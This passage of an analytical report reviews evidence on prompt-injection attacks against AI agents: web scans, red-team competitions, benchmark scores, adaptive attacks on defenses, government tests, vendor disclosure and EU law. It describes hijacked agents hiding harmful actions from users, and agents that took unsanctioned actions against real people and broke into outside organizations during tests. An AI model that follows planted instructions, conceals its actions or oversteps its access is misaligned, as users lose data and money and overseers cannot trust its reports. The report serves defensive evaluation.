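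Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It searched monthly archives of two to three billion pages for known patterns, had Gemini judge whether the suspicious text was out of place, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to win better treatment from AI search tools, and notices meant to keep AI systems away. Some of the text was meant to help readers, for example by asking AI summaries to include relevant context.

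Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several sites with instructions to delete all the files on a user's computer. It judged the deletion attempts unlikely to succeed. The attackers trying to steal data did not use the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, which suggests that criminals had not yet adopted those methods at scale.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, because agents can now do more for whoever controls them and attackers can automate more of their work.

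Both studies probably undercount skilled attackers the most, because they searched for familiar phrases, which someone trying to get past a filter has good reason to avoid. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. Such scans would not find the planted email that hid a deadline notice.

There is less evidence of criminal use, and it comes mostly from companies that sell protection and from the trade press. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint published its own evidence of real injections in the same week as Google. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. The development of these tools is a reason to prepare, but does not show that anyone has lost money or data.

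Neither web study could have measured such losses, because both examined pages, not what users' agents did after reading them. The companies that run the agents are better placed to know. Anthropic's attack library draws partly on monitoring of real use, so the company has presumably seen real attempts, but it has not said how many there were, how many succeeded against users or what losses they caused.

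## What have outside tests established?

Most of the figures so far come from companies that sell the agents they test. Outsiders have attacked many of the same models in public competitions, government tests and academic studies. They have found large differences between models, and in the main competition no model withstood every attack. They have learned much less about finished products, because most of these tests targeted a model without its product's safeguards. Many of the tests also relied on the developers' money or help.

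### The Gray Swan competition

The planted email that hid a deadline notice comes from a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, which Dziemian and colleagues analyzed in a March 2026 paper. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from nine developers, competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent had tools such as email, online shopping or home controls. In 15, it worked on a software project, where an attack might make it insert a backdoor, a hidden way into the program. In the other eight, it operated a computer through the screen.

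To count as successful, most attacks had to pass two checks. Software verified that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model graded whether the final answer hid it from the user. Seven scenarios used only the first check, and two used only the second. Gray Swan included the second check because earlier research had largely ignored whether an attack stays hidden.

The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario those models faced. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones resisted attacks better, with success rates of 0.5% against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. Across all developers, capability was a poor predictor of resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score about 85%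 on a difficult science exam, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The correlation between exam score and attack success was −0.31, but with only 13 models the true relationship could be anything from strongly negative to weakly positive.

The secrecy rule, which counts only hidden harmful actions, lowers some models' rates more than others'. By the grader's standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid about half of its harmful actions, while Opus 4.5 hid only about 24%. Counting every harmful action would raise Gemini's rate to about 16% and Opus 4.5's to roughly 2.1% (0.5% ÷ 0.237).

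Gemini's rate is 17 times that of Opus 4.5 under the competition's rules, but less than eight times if every harmful action counts, whether or not the agent tells the user about it. Users are better off knowing that an agent has deleted their files, but telling them doesn't restore the files.

Hijacking attempts succeeded most often against agents with tools such as email (4.82%), followed by computer-use agents (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have resembled material from the models' safety training. If so, less familiar coding work could be riskier than this rate implies. The order differs between models, and both Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2%) and Opus 4.5 (1.1%) were weakest in computer use.

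Participants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would, which raises these rates. But a stronger attacker can exceed them, as OpenAI's GPT-Red did on a copy of the competition.

The results are also limited because only Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it acts. The other models ran without it, although many customers use it. This is hard to correct for, because reasoning can make attacks either less or more likely to succeed. In Anthropic's July tests without safeguards, reasoning cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

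### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. A successful attack doesn't always work again even on the same model, and for the most robust models the repeat rate was only somewhere above 50%. An attack that had beaten Opus 4.5 was therefore roughly as likely to work on another model as on Opus 4.5.

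Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore see few succeed, but that result is little evidence that the model is secure.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, helped analyze data from a large red-teaming competition. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses in how models in general follow instructions. But participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are.

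The replay included one newer Google model, Gemini 3 Pro. Of the attacks, 16% succeeded against it, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that improvement may be because participants had tailored some of the attacks to the older model and none to the newer one.

### The scores that vendors report

The Gray Swan benchmark that vendors now quote builds on this competition but uses attacks from later rounds. For its first edition, participants attacked leading models in 28 new scenarios, trying to cause irreversible harm such as stolen data, destroyed files or unwanted payments. Anthropic published the results in July 2026.

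| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The figure for Fable 5 comes from a chart that The Decoder reproduced. OpenAI's models differ from each other almost as much as Sol differs from the Claude models, so a buyer of a cheaper model from the same family may get much weaker protection. Anthropic also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but warns that the Gemini result isn't comparable, because participants had attacked that model directly.

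In September, OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. That is about four times the 2.0% for Opus 5, but the tests were too different to show that Astra is four times as easy to hijack. Opus 5 faced 1,130 attacks without added safeguards. Astra faced 1,810 attacks with its safeguards on, including some from a new round in April 2026. The newer attacks raised Astra's figure, and the safeguards lowered it.

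A fairer comparison uses Anthropic's later result for Opus 5, which was 4.8% on 1,804 attacks, because these are nearly the same attacks that Astra faced. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from the German IT firm ctsd, compares this figure with Astra's 8.5%. Astra's rate is then about 1.8 times Opus 5's, down from more than four times.

| | Opus 5, July | Opus 5, September | GPT-6 Astra, September |
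|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the benchmark | 1,130 | 1,804 | 1,810 |
| Injection safeguards | Off | Probably off | On |
| Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% | 8.5% |

Even this pair isn't directly comparable. If Anthropic left its injection safeguards off again, Opus 5's real lead is probably larger than it appears from the 1.8 figure. The cybersecurity filter that sent some of Opus 5's requests to an older model may also have raised its rate. ctsd presents 8.5% as the share of cases in which Astra fails, but that is the rate when the attacker is allowed 15 attempts, so a single malicious document would succeed less often.

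The results also give a rough idea of how much harder the April round was. If nothing changed in the original 28 scenarios, the average success rate in the nine added since then must have been

(37 × 4.8% − 28 × 2.0%) ÷ 9 ≈ 13.5% for Opus 5

(37 × 27.0% − 28 × 20.0%) ÷ 9 ≈ 49% for GPT-5.6 Sol

These estimates assume that both companies used the same 37 scenarios and changed nothing else, which isn't quite true of Anthropic. Still, both models seem to have done far worse on the new material than the old, and the next round could raise their rates again. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 has the best result of any Claude model on the benchmark so far.

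Other published scores don't fit into this comparison. VentureBeat reports that Meta tested LlamaFirewall, a separate set of safeguards, on the public AgentDojo benchmark, where it cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. The test measured the safeguards on a fixed set of tasks, so it provides little evidence about any Meta product.

In November 2026, the security company PromptArmor published *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built from long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor says no other known benchmark had broken. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when models look vulnerable. However, it verifies each success with software, which leaves less room for generous grading than a model's judgment would.

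### Attackers who study the defense

All these benchmarks use attacks written in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks tailored to each defense and plenty of computing power. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

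The gap between fixed and adapted attacks was especially large for two defenses that rely on how the prompt is written. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks had succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One of the two, Spotlighting, marks which text the model should trust. Mozilla's labels for web content in Tabstack use a similar idea. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people also beat these defenses in every scenario, including those where all the fixed attacks had failed.

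The study shows that these defenses can fail, but it doesn't measure how much effort a criminal would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave attackers large resources and, in some settings, full access to the model's internal workings. They also tested each defense alone and didn't attack any company's complete set of safeguards, whereas a product such as Claude Code combines several defenses.

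For these reasons, 90% is a poor estimate of the risk to users. But the study casts doubt on low success rates measured with fixed attacks, including LlamaFirewall's 1.75%. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

### Government tests

CAISI had found a similar gap in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of the model in AgentDojo's simulated office, travel, Slack and banking environments. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then developed new attacks using some of the office tasks and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the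 other three environments.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old, so the 81% figure is not evidence about current products. The comparison is still useful because the held-back tasks show that the attackers had found a general weakness, rather than just tuning their text to particular tasks.

CAISI also repeated attacks with five different harmful goals. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25 attempts. If every goal had been equally easy to achieve, the rate would have risen much more, so some goals must have stayed difficult. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, because an average gives the same weight to sending a harmless email and to running a malicious program. In its tests, agents often ran the malicious program, which could give an attacker access to the user's computer.

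In a separate evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones. Attackers got DeepSeek agents to send phishing emails, run malware and hand over login credentials. CAISI is a US agency that compares Chinese and American products, so it has a national interest in the result. The Gray Swan competition provides some independent evidence. Attackers succeeded against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced, but the same was true of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

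AISI has worked more through large public challenges. In March and April 2025, it ran one with Gray Swan that covered 22 models and 44 harmful behaviors and paid $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan announced that April that CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, had joined as a co-judge. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. That rate is close to the 3.2% in the later competition, but probably by coincidence, because the models, scenarios and rules for success all differed.

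AISI also examines safeguards that outsiders can't normally see. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarizes OpenAI's account, OpenAI gave AISI non-public tools and design details, and AISI sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes. At least part of this work concerned jailbreaks, so it is only indirect evidence about prompt injection.

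Government testing can itself cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents had acted against real people and open-source projects during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Noqta's *UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to use fake identities to compromise software that other programs depend on. AISI attributed 17 actions to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't establish the models' relative risk, because several actions can come from one run and the two models may not have had equal numbers of runs. No attacker had provoked the agents, so the episode is evidence of overreach, not of weak resistance to prompt injection.

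### Who paid, and what did they test?

Few of these tests are independent of the companies whose models they cover.

| Test | Who paid for it or helped design it | What the testers attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition | AISI and AI developers sponsored it; AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design scenarios | Models with largely simulated tools |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Gray Swan, AISI, CAISI and model developers | Claude models without added safeguards; other companies' models through public access points |
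| Adaptive-attack study | Researchers from AI companies, universities and other groups | Published defenses, one at a time |
| CAISI hijacking tests | CAISI, with testers from AISI | One model in simulated workplaces |
| Commissioned test of Claude Code | Anthropic | A product with auto mode on |

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also co-wrote the competition paper, together with staff from both government institutes. Google is not among the co-authors or the named design partners, and its model came last. The organizers took precautions that would have made favoritism difficult. Participants saw the models under random names, and software decided whether most of the harmful actions had taken place. Amazon was a design partner, yet 51% of the replayed attacks succeeded against its Nova 1 Premier, almost the worst rate of any model.

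Partners may gain an advantage in later tests because Gray Swan gives each partner the attacks on its own models, and a developer can train on them. Its next model would resist those attacks, which makes users safer, but its score might improve more than its resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Developers outside the partnership don't get the same help. Gray Swan also depends commercially on the industry, since developers such as Anthropic use its attack software.

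CAISI and AISI don't sell security products, which makes them more independent, but they need a developer's cooperation to see anything that isn't public. The developer may also publish the results itself, as OpenAI did with AISI's tests of Astra.

Outsiders have rarely run large tests of finished products. One case shows how much results can depend on the choice of attacks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a targeted attack that made the product run his code roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

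Trajectory Labs' results for GPT-5.6 Sol probably come from the same test, because the rates match 137 successes out of 720 without Auto-review and 42 out of 720 with it. If so, Claude Code clearly beat the OpenAI setup on those scenarios, although Sol ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's browser extension.

Rehberger's sample is small, but it shows that the commissioned result doesn't apply to every attack. Even three successes in five attempts would mean that this attack's true success rate was very probably above 15%. The two results are compatible because the firm measured how well the product resists a prepared collection of attacks, while Rehberger looked for one attack that would work. He did not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter such an attack.

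### Is browser injection solved?

The Decoder's suggestion that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection is based on Anthropic's July browser test, in which no attack succeeded with auto mode on. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Opus 5 later withstood every attack in Anthropic's harder browser test.

The best evidence for the claim comes from a weaker model in the July test. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded (about 383 of 1,290), and with auto mode on, none did. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that auto mode would miss at most about 0.8% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, if the attacks were independent, or about 4% if only the 71 scenarios in which they succeeded count as independent. So auto mode can protect even a model that is easy to hijack in the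 browser, at least from the kind of attacks Anthropic used.

The Decoder notes that the zero result applies only with auto mode, so it doesn't cover browser agents that other companies build on Opus 5 without those safeguards.

Some of the opposing evidence is out of date. Fortune (2025) reported in December that security researchers had manipulated ChatGPT Atlas soon after its launch, and that Brave considered all AI-powered browsers vulnerable. OpenAI said the same month that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Both predate a model and safeguards released seven months later.

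More recent results are harder to dismiss. When Anthropic tested its November 2025 browser safeguards with stronger attacks, the attack success rate rose from the published 1.4% to 16.7%. Rehberger's attack succeeded against auto mode in a coding product about a month after the browser result of no successful attacks. Agents in auto mode also still combine trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single input, the weakness that CAISI blames for hijacking.

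The disagreement is partly about what "solved" means. Nasr and colleagues follow the usual standard in computer security, under which a defense isn't robust if any adaptive attacker can reliably beat it. No browser agent is known to meet that standard. OpenAI has the more modest aim of making attacks harder and more expensive, and auto mode has probably made a lot of progress toward that for common attacks. That may be enough for someone comparing hotel prices, but not for a company whose agent can move large sums of money.

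The claim would be more convincing if outsiders with time to study the safeguards had tried to hijack the finished browser product and failed. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from live bug bounties, in which participants attacked its latest model directly. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it released the model in July.

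## How do launch practices compare across vendors?

Outsiders have tested few finished agent products, so buyers mostly have to rely on the documents vendors publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index, the broadest survey of these documents, covers 30 products and found no internal safety results for 25 of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published much more about their agents, but a vendor that publishes more isn't necessarily selling a safer product.

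### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each product, such as its price, its tools and how a user can stop it. They used public documents up to December 31, 2025, and corrections from a few vendors, but did not test the products. A gap in the Index therefore means that the vendor published nothing on that point, though it may have done the work privately.

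| What the public documents contained | Products (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No guardrails of any kind | 9 |
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |

Eight of the Index's 45 fields concern safety, and 135 of the 240 entries in those fields (56%) were empty across the 30 products. Only 92 of the 1,110 entries in the other fields (8%) were empty, so vendors documented other matters much more fully than safety.

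The four system cards covered ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But elsewhere in the same paper, Staufer and colleagues say that only ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card, perhaps because the other two cards also cover the underlying model.

The AI Agent Index counts products, so companies with several products weigh more heavily in its results. Its website lists 30 products from 22 companies, including five from OpenAI. Only three of the 22 companies had published a card for an agent.

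Many vendors that build on another company's model publish nothing about the agent and leave the safety reporting to the model's developer. Staufer, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, says many agent developers "tick the AI safety box" this way. Almost every product in the Index runs on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so vendors can usually point to a model card. That card may show how often the model follows planted instructions, but it can't show what the vendor's harness then lets the model do or whether anyone has to approve those actions.

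Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entries. About a quarter replied, and they made substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. Some of the empty fields may therefore be oversights that vendors did not correct.

### Chat, browser and business agents

Safety information was scarcest for the products that do the most without a person watching.

| Type of agent | Products | Typical autonomy level | Safety fields left empty |
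|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1 to 3 | 44% |
| Browser | 5 | 4 to 5 | 60% |
| Business | 13 | 3 to 5 once deployed | 66% |

Chat agents may have more safety information because of which companies make them, rather than because of their type. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make seven of the 12 chat agents, and these companies report more than most. Reporting also varies more within types than between them. Claude Code, which the Index classes as a chat agent, was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Manus and Moonshot's Kimi, also chat agents, had information in one field each.

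The three types also differed in when they asked for approval. Coding agents that run in a terminal asked before editing files or running commands. Most browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Business platforms generally left the decision to the customer. Some of this is already out of date, since Claude Code now starts in auto mode.

Makers of business agents tend to document compliance instead of safety tests. They cite standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, under which an auditor checks how a company protects its data and systems. These audits are useful because a vendor's poorly secured staff accounts can endanger its customers, but a company can pass one and still sell an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email. The Index found no documented way to stop HubSpot's agents, IBM's watsonx or n8n while they were running, though each had compliance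 documents or a large customer base that might reassure a buyer.

The Index includes five agents from companies incorporated in China, and only one of those companies, Z.ai, had published a safety framework. Of the other 25 products, 14 had one. Two native Chinese speakers checked the coverage, including documents available only in Mandarin, so language alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Staufer and colleagues caution that Chinese companies may follow standards they don't document publicly. They searched only in English and Mandarin, so they may have understated what vendors publish in other languages.

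### The vendors compared

The next table extends the comparison to late 2026 where newer documents allow it. "Not found" means Staufer and colleagues looked and found nothing public by the end of 2025. "Absent" means the product is known to lack the feature. "Open" means the Index does not cover the product or is inconclusive on the point.

| Vendor and date of evidence | Report on the agent itself | Injection results by surface | Outside testing | Approval by default | Containment | Bounty |
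|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2026 | ChatGPT agent, Codex, dots | Some | Yes | Before sensitive actions | Sandbox in Codex; separate computer for each dot | Yes, covers injection |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | Claude Code; later model cards include agent tests | Coding, computer use, browser | Yes | Classifier approves most actions | Sandbox for Claude Code; virtual machine for Cowork | Yes, covers injection |
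| Google, early 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Relative improvements only | Yes, of models | Before payments, messages and sensitive sites | Limits on sites in Chrome | Yes, covers Chrome's agent |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio, end of 2025 | Not found | Open | Not found | Customer decides | Open | Open |
| Perplexity Comet, end of 2025 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Absent | Not found | Open |
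| Meta, mid-2026 | Open | One model's score, published by Anthropic | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Manus, end of 2025 | Not found | Open | Not found | Open | Open | Open |
| HubSpot Breeze, end of 2025 | Not found | Not found | Yes, results unpublished | Yes, but automatic triggers can bypass it | Acts mainly on the company's own data | Open |

The rows for Microsoft, Perplexity, Manus and HubSpot describe the end of 2025. These companies may have published more since, so comparing them with OpenAI's position a year later would be unfair. The Index includes no Meta products, so the many open entries in Meta's row are not evidence that it does less than the others.

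Perplexity's Comet shows why safeguards need separate labels for "absent" and "not found". Staufer and colleagues report that Comet worked on its own after a user gave it a task, which is a fact about the product. They also found no sandbox, but Perplexity could have had one without describing it.

Google's browser agent is a clearer example of safety work done out of public view. Parker describes software that builds malicious test websites and uses them to attack the agent in Chrome. The software concentrates on attacks that could reach many people, such as those in social media posts and advertisements, and on attacks that could do lasting harm by making payments or stealing passwords. Google's engineers use the resulting attack success rates to check each change they make. Buyers would want these figures, but Parker's account includes none of them.

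Anthropic gives the clearest breakdown of prompt injection results by surface. OpenAI used to publish a different breakdown. The security company NeuralTrust, in a blog post on the GPT-5.6 system card, quotes scores for GPT-5.6 Sol of 1.000 against attacks through connected apps and 0.910 against attacks through function calls. If these scores are the share of attacks resisted, 9% of the function-call attacks succeeded and none of the connected-app attacks did. OpenAI retired both tests in September, so readers can't track this difference in later models.

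Vendors may also publish test results after launch. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on June 26, 2026, and added the results of GPT-Red's attacks on August 3. Customers who adopted the model at launch waited more than five weeks for the results of its most demanding injection tests.

"Outside testing" can mean testing the product, the underlying models or the vendor's own security. Outside testers attacked dots in realistic workspaces, while the outside testers Google named examined its models. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that researchers from the firm Cathedral would use its models to look for weaknesses in its systems. This work could protect customers' data, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI's agents resist planted instructions.

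Bounties appear to be the most widespread practice, though the Index's count of 18 includes programs that only give researchers a way to report a flaw. Paying for flaws in the agent itself is a stronger commitment. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who breach the security boundaries of Chrome's agent.

Even the vendors that publish the most are hard to rank. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to condense the September 2026 model releases into Pokémon-style cards. They found that labs often test different things, and that two labs reporting the same benchmark may have used different versions, tools or settings.

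### Agent builder platforms

With an agent builder platform, the customer finishes the product, so the vendor can't fully test it before launch. On HubSpot Breeze, a typical example, the customer fills in a ready-made prompt template, chooses which tools the agent may use, and decides which actions need approval.

Suppose a travel agency uses Breeze to handle booking changes. OpenAI supplies the model, because Breeze supports only OpenAI's models. HubSpot supplies the harness and a protection layer based on Purple Llama, Meta's collection of safety tools. The agency writes the instructions and connects its booking records. Breeze requires approval by default, but the agency sets the agent to start automatically whenever a customer record changes, which lets it run without approval.

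A stranger then writes a message that leads the agent to cancel another traveler's booking. OpenAI's model follows the instructions in the message, HubSpot's protection layer misses them, and the agency has let the agent cancel bookings without supervision. Any of the three companies could have prevented the harm, and each can reasonably blame the other two.

None of them could easily have foreseen it either. Staufer and colleagues note that a platform can't anticipate every use of its product and a customer can't inspect the model. HubSpot had an outside firm, PacketLabs, carry out a penetration test (an authorized attempt to break into a system). But HubSpot published neither the method nor the results, so the agency couldn't find out whether the testers had tried prompt injection.

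Microsoft Copilot Studio raises the same problem, and its agents can act with more autonomy. Customers set up the triggers, actions and guardrails, and the finished agent can start when an email arrives and complete its work with nobody involved. Such an agent is designed to read text from strangers, so its safety depends heavily on how much the customer allows it to do.

Salesforce Agentforce, Zapier and OpenAI's AgentKit offer guardrails as optional modules and provide little information about protections that are always on. Yet OpenAI published system cards for ChatGPT agent and Codex, so a buyer can't assume that a vendor's best-documented product is typical of the rest.

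The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility by what each party controls. Model developers should anticipate how customers will use their models and keep working on defenses against prompt injection. Deployers, such as a travel agency, should restrict the agent's access to what its task requires, run it in a sandbox, watch for unusual behavior and, where appropriate, keep logs for investigating incidents. Users choose which tasks to hand over and which permissions to grant. The Forum also gives a role to the shops and websites that agents visit, which may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.

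Assigning much of the work to customers suits the Forum's members, which are AI developers. The division still makes sense for permissions, since only the travel agency knows whether its agent needs the power to cancel bookings. It makes less sense for detecting attacks, because platforms with ready-made templates appeal to businesses without engineers, which are unlikely to notice when their agents start behaving oddly. The Index found that for many business agents it was unclear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

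Customers can also change an agent's safety without realizing it. Nine products in the Index let them choose between models from different companies. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, attackers succeeded about 20 times as often against GPT-5.6 Luna as against Claude Opus 5. A customer who switched to Luna to save money could lose more protection than the platform's own guardrails provide, and any tests of the old configuration would no longer apply. Staufer and colleagues recommend testing agents with the tools they will use, which only the customer can arrange on a builder platform.

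### Does disclosure track safety?

Vendors that publish a lot about safety don't always have safer products. Anthropic has published the most detailed injection results, and its recent models have some of the lowest attack success rates, but this link may be partly because vendors are more willing to publish good results. Google has consistently published less, yet its models went from last place in the Gray Swan competition to among the strongest on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. A buyer could not have inferred that improvement from how much Google disclosed.

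Known security incidents are an equally poor guide. The Index lists eight products with incidents or reported security concerns, including Claude Code, which had the fullest safety documentation, and Manus, which had almost none. Researchers tend to attack popular products, so a product may have no known incidents only because researchers haven't examined it.

In theory, competition should push vendors to publish test results. Suppose three vendors run the same test and get attack success rates of 2%, 10% and 30%. If none publishes, buyers who know only the average will assume 14% for each. The first vendor gains by revealing its 2%. Buyers then assume 20% for the other two, so the second vendor gains by revealing its 10%. Only the third vendor stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its rate is the highest.

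This reasoning fails if buyers can't compare the numbers or don't notice when a vendor publishes none, and both problems are common in this market. A vendor that reports 10% on a hard test looks worse than one that reports 2% on an easy one. Anthropic originally reported 1.4% for its browser agent, and customers only learned how optimistic that was because Anthropic also published the 16.7% from its harder test. A vendor that published neither figure would have avoided the embarrassment.

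Vendors that disclose poor safety results also attract attention that they could avoid by reporting nothing. OpenAI disclosed that Sol took unauthorized actions more often than its predecessor, and NeuralTrust's post on GPT-5.6 treats this as the most important finding. NeuralTrust sells protection for AI systems, so it has a reason to stress the point, but the warning was accurate and useful to customers.

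Legal risk may further discourage disclosure. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, argues that a US Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence under consumer-protection law. Lawyers might therefore advise vendors to publish less. But the risk is greatest for sweeping promises, because a claim that a product is secure is harder to defend than a report that 3.70% of attacks succeeded in a described test.

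A missing figure should make a buyer more cautious, but it doesn't prove the product is weak. A published failure rate can be a reason to trust a vendor's other figures. A large customer can ask for unpublished results, including the number of attempts, which safeguards were on, and which version the vendor tested.

### What EU law requires

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, including the models inside agents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out the main duties. Every provider must document certain information about its model and make that information available to the authorities or to companies that build on the model. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale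 harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control.

None of these duties requires a vendor to publish how often attackers can hijack its agent. The information intended for companies that build on a model could still help platforms such as HubSpot, which rely on another company's testing.

A separate rule requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or other interactive AI system. At the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 products in the Index had no documented practice of disclosing this by default, and business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers. The AI Office enforces the rule when the same company provides both the system and its model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities handle most other cases, which would normally include an agent built on Breeze.

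The Commission has started to use its new AI powers. On September 1, it announced it had sent questions to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests come before any formal investigation. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces a regulation, in force since August 10, on how the Commission obtains technical access to models, appoints independent experts and runs proceedings that can end in a fine.

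Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the requests to providers of the most advanced models cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor their models' use. One question is whether models run in environments they can't break out of. These topics overlap with the vendor comparison above, but the answers go to the Commission and might not give buyers new figures.

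OpenAI and Anthropic face closer scrutiny because their agents broke into outside organizations during tests in the summer of 2026. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. A violation could cost a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

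The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents were in testing when they reached outside systems. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.
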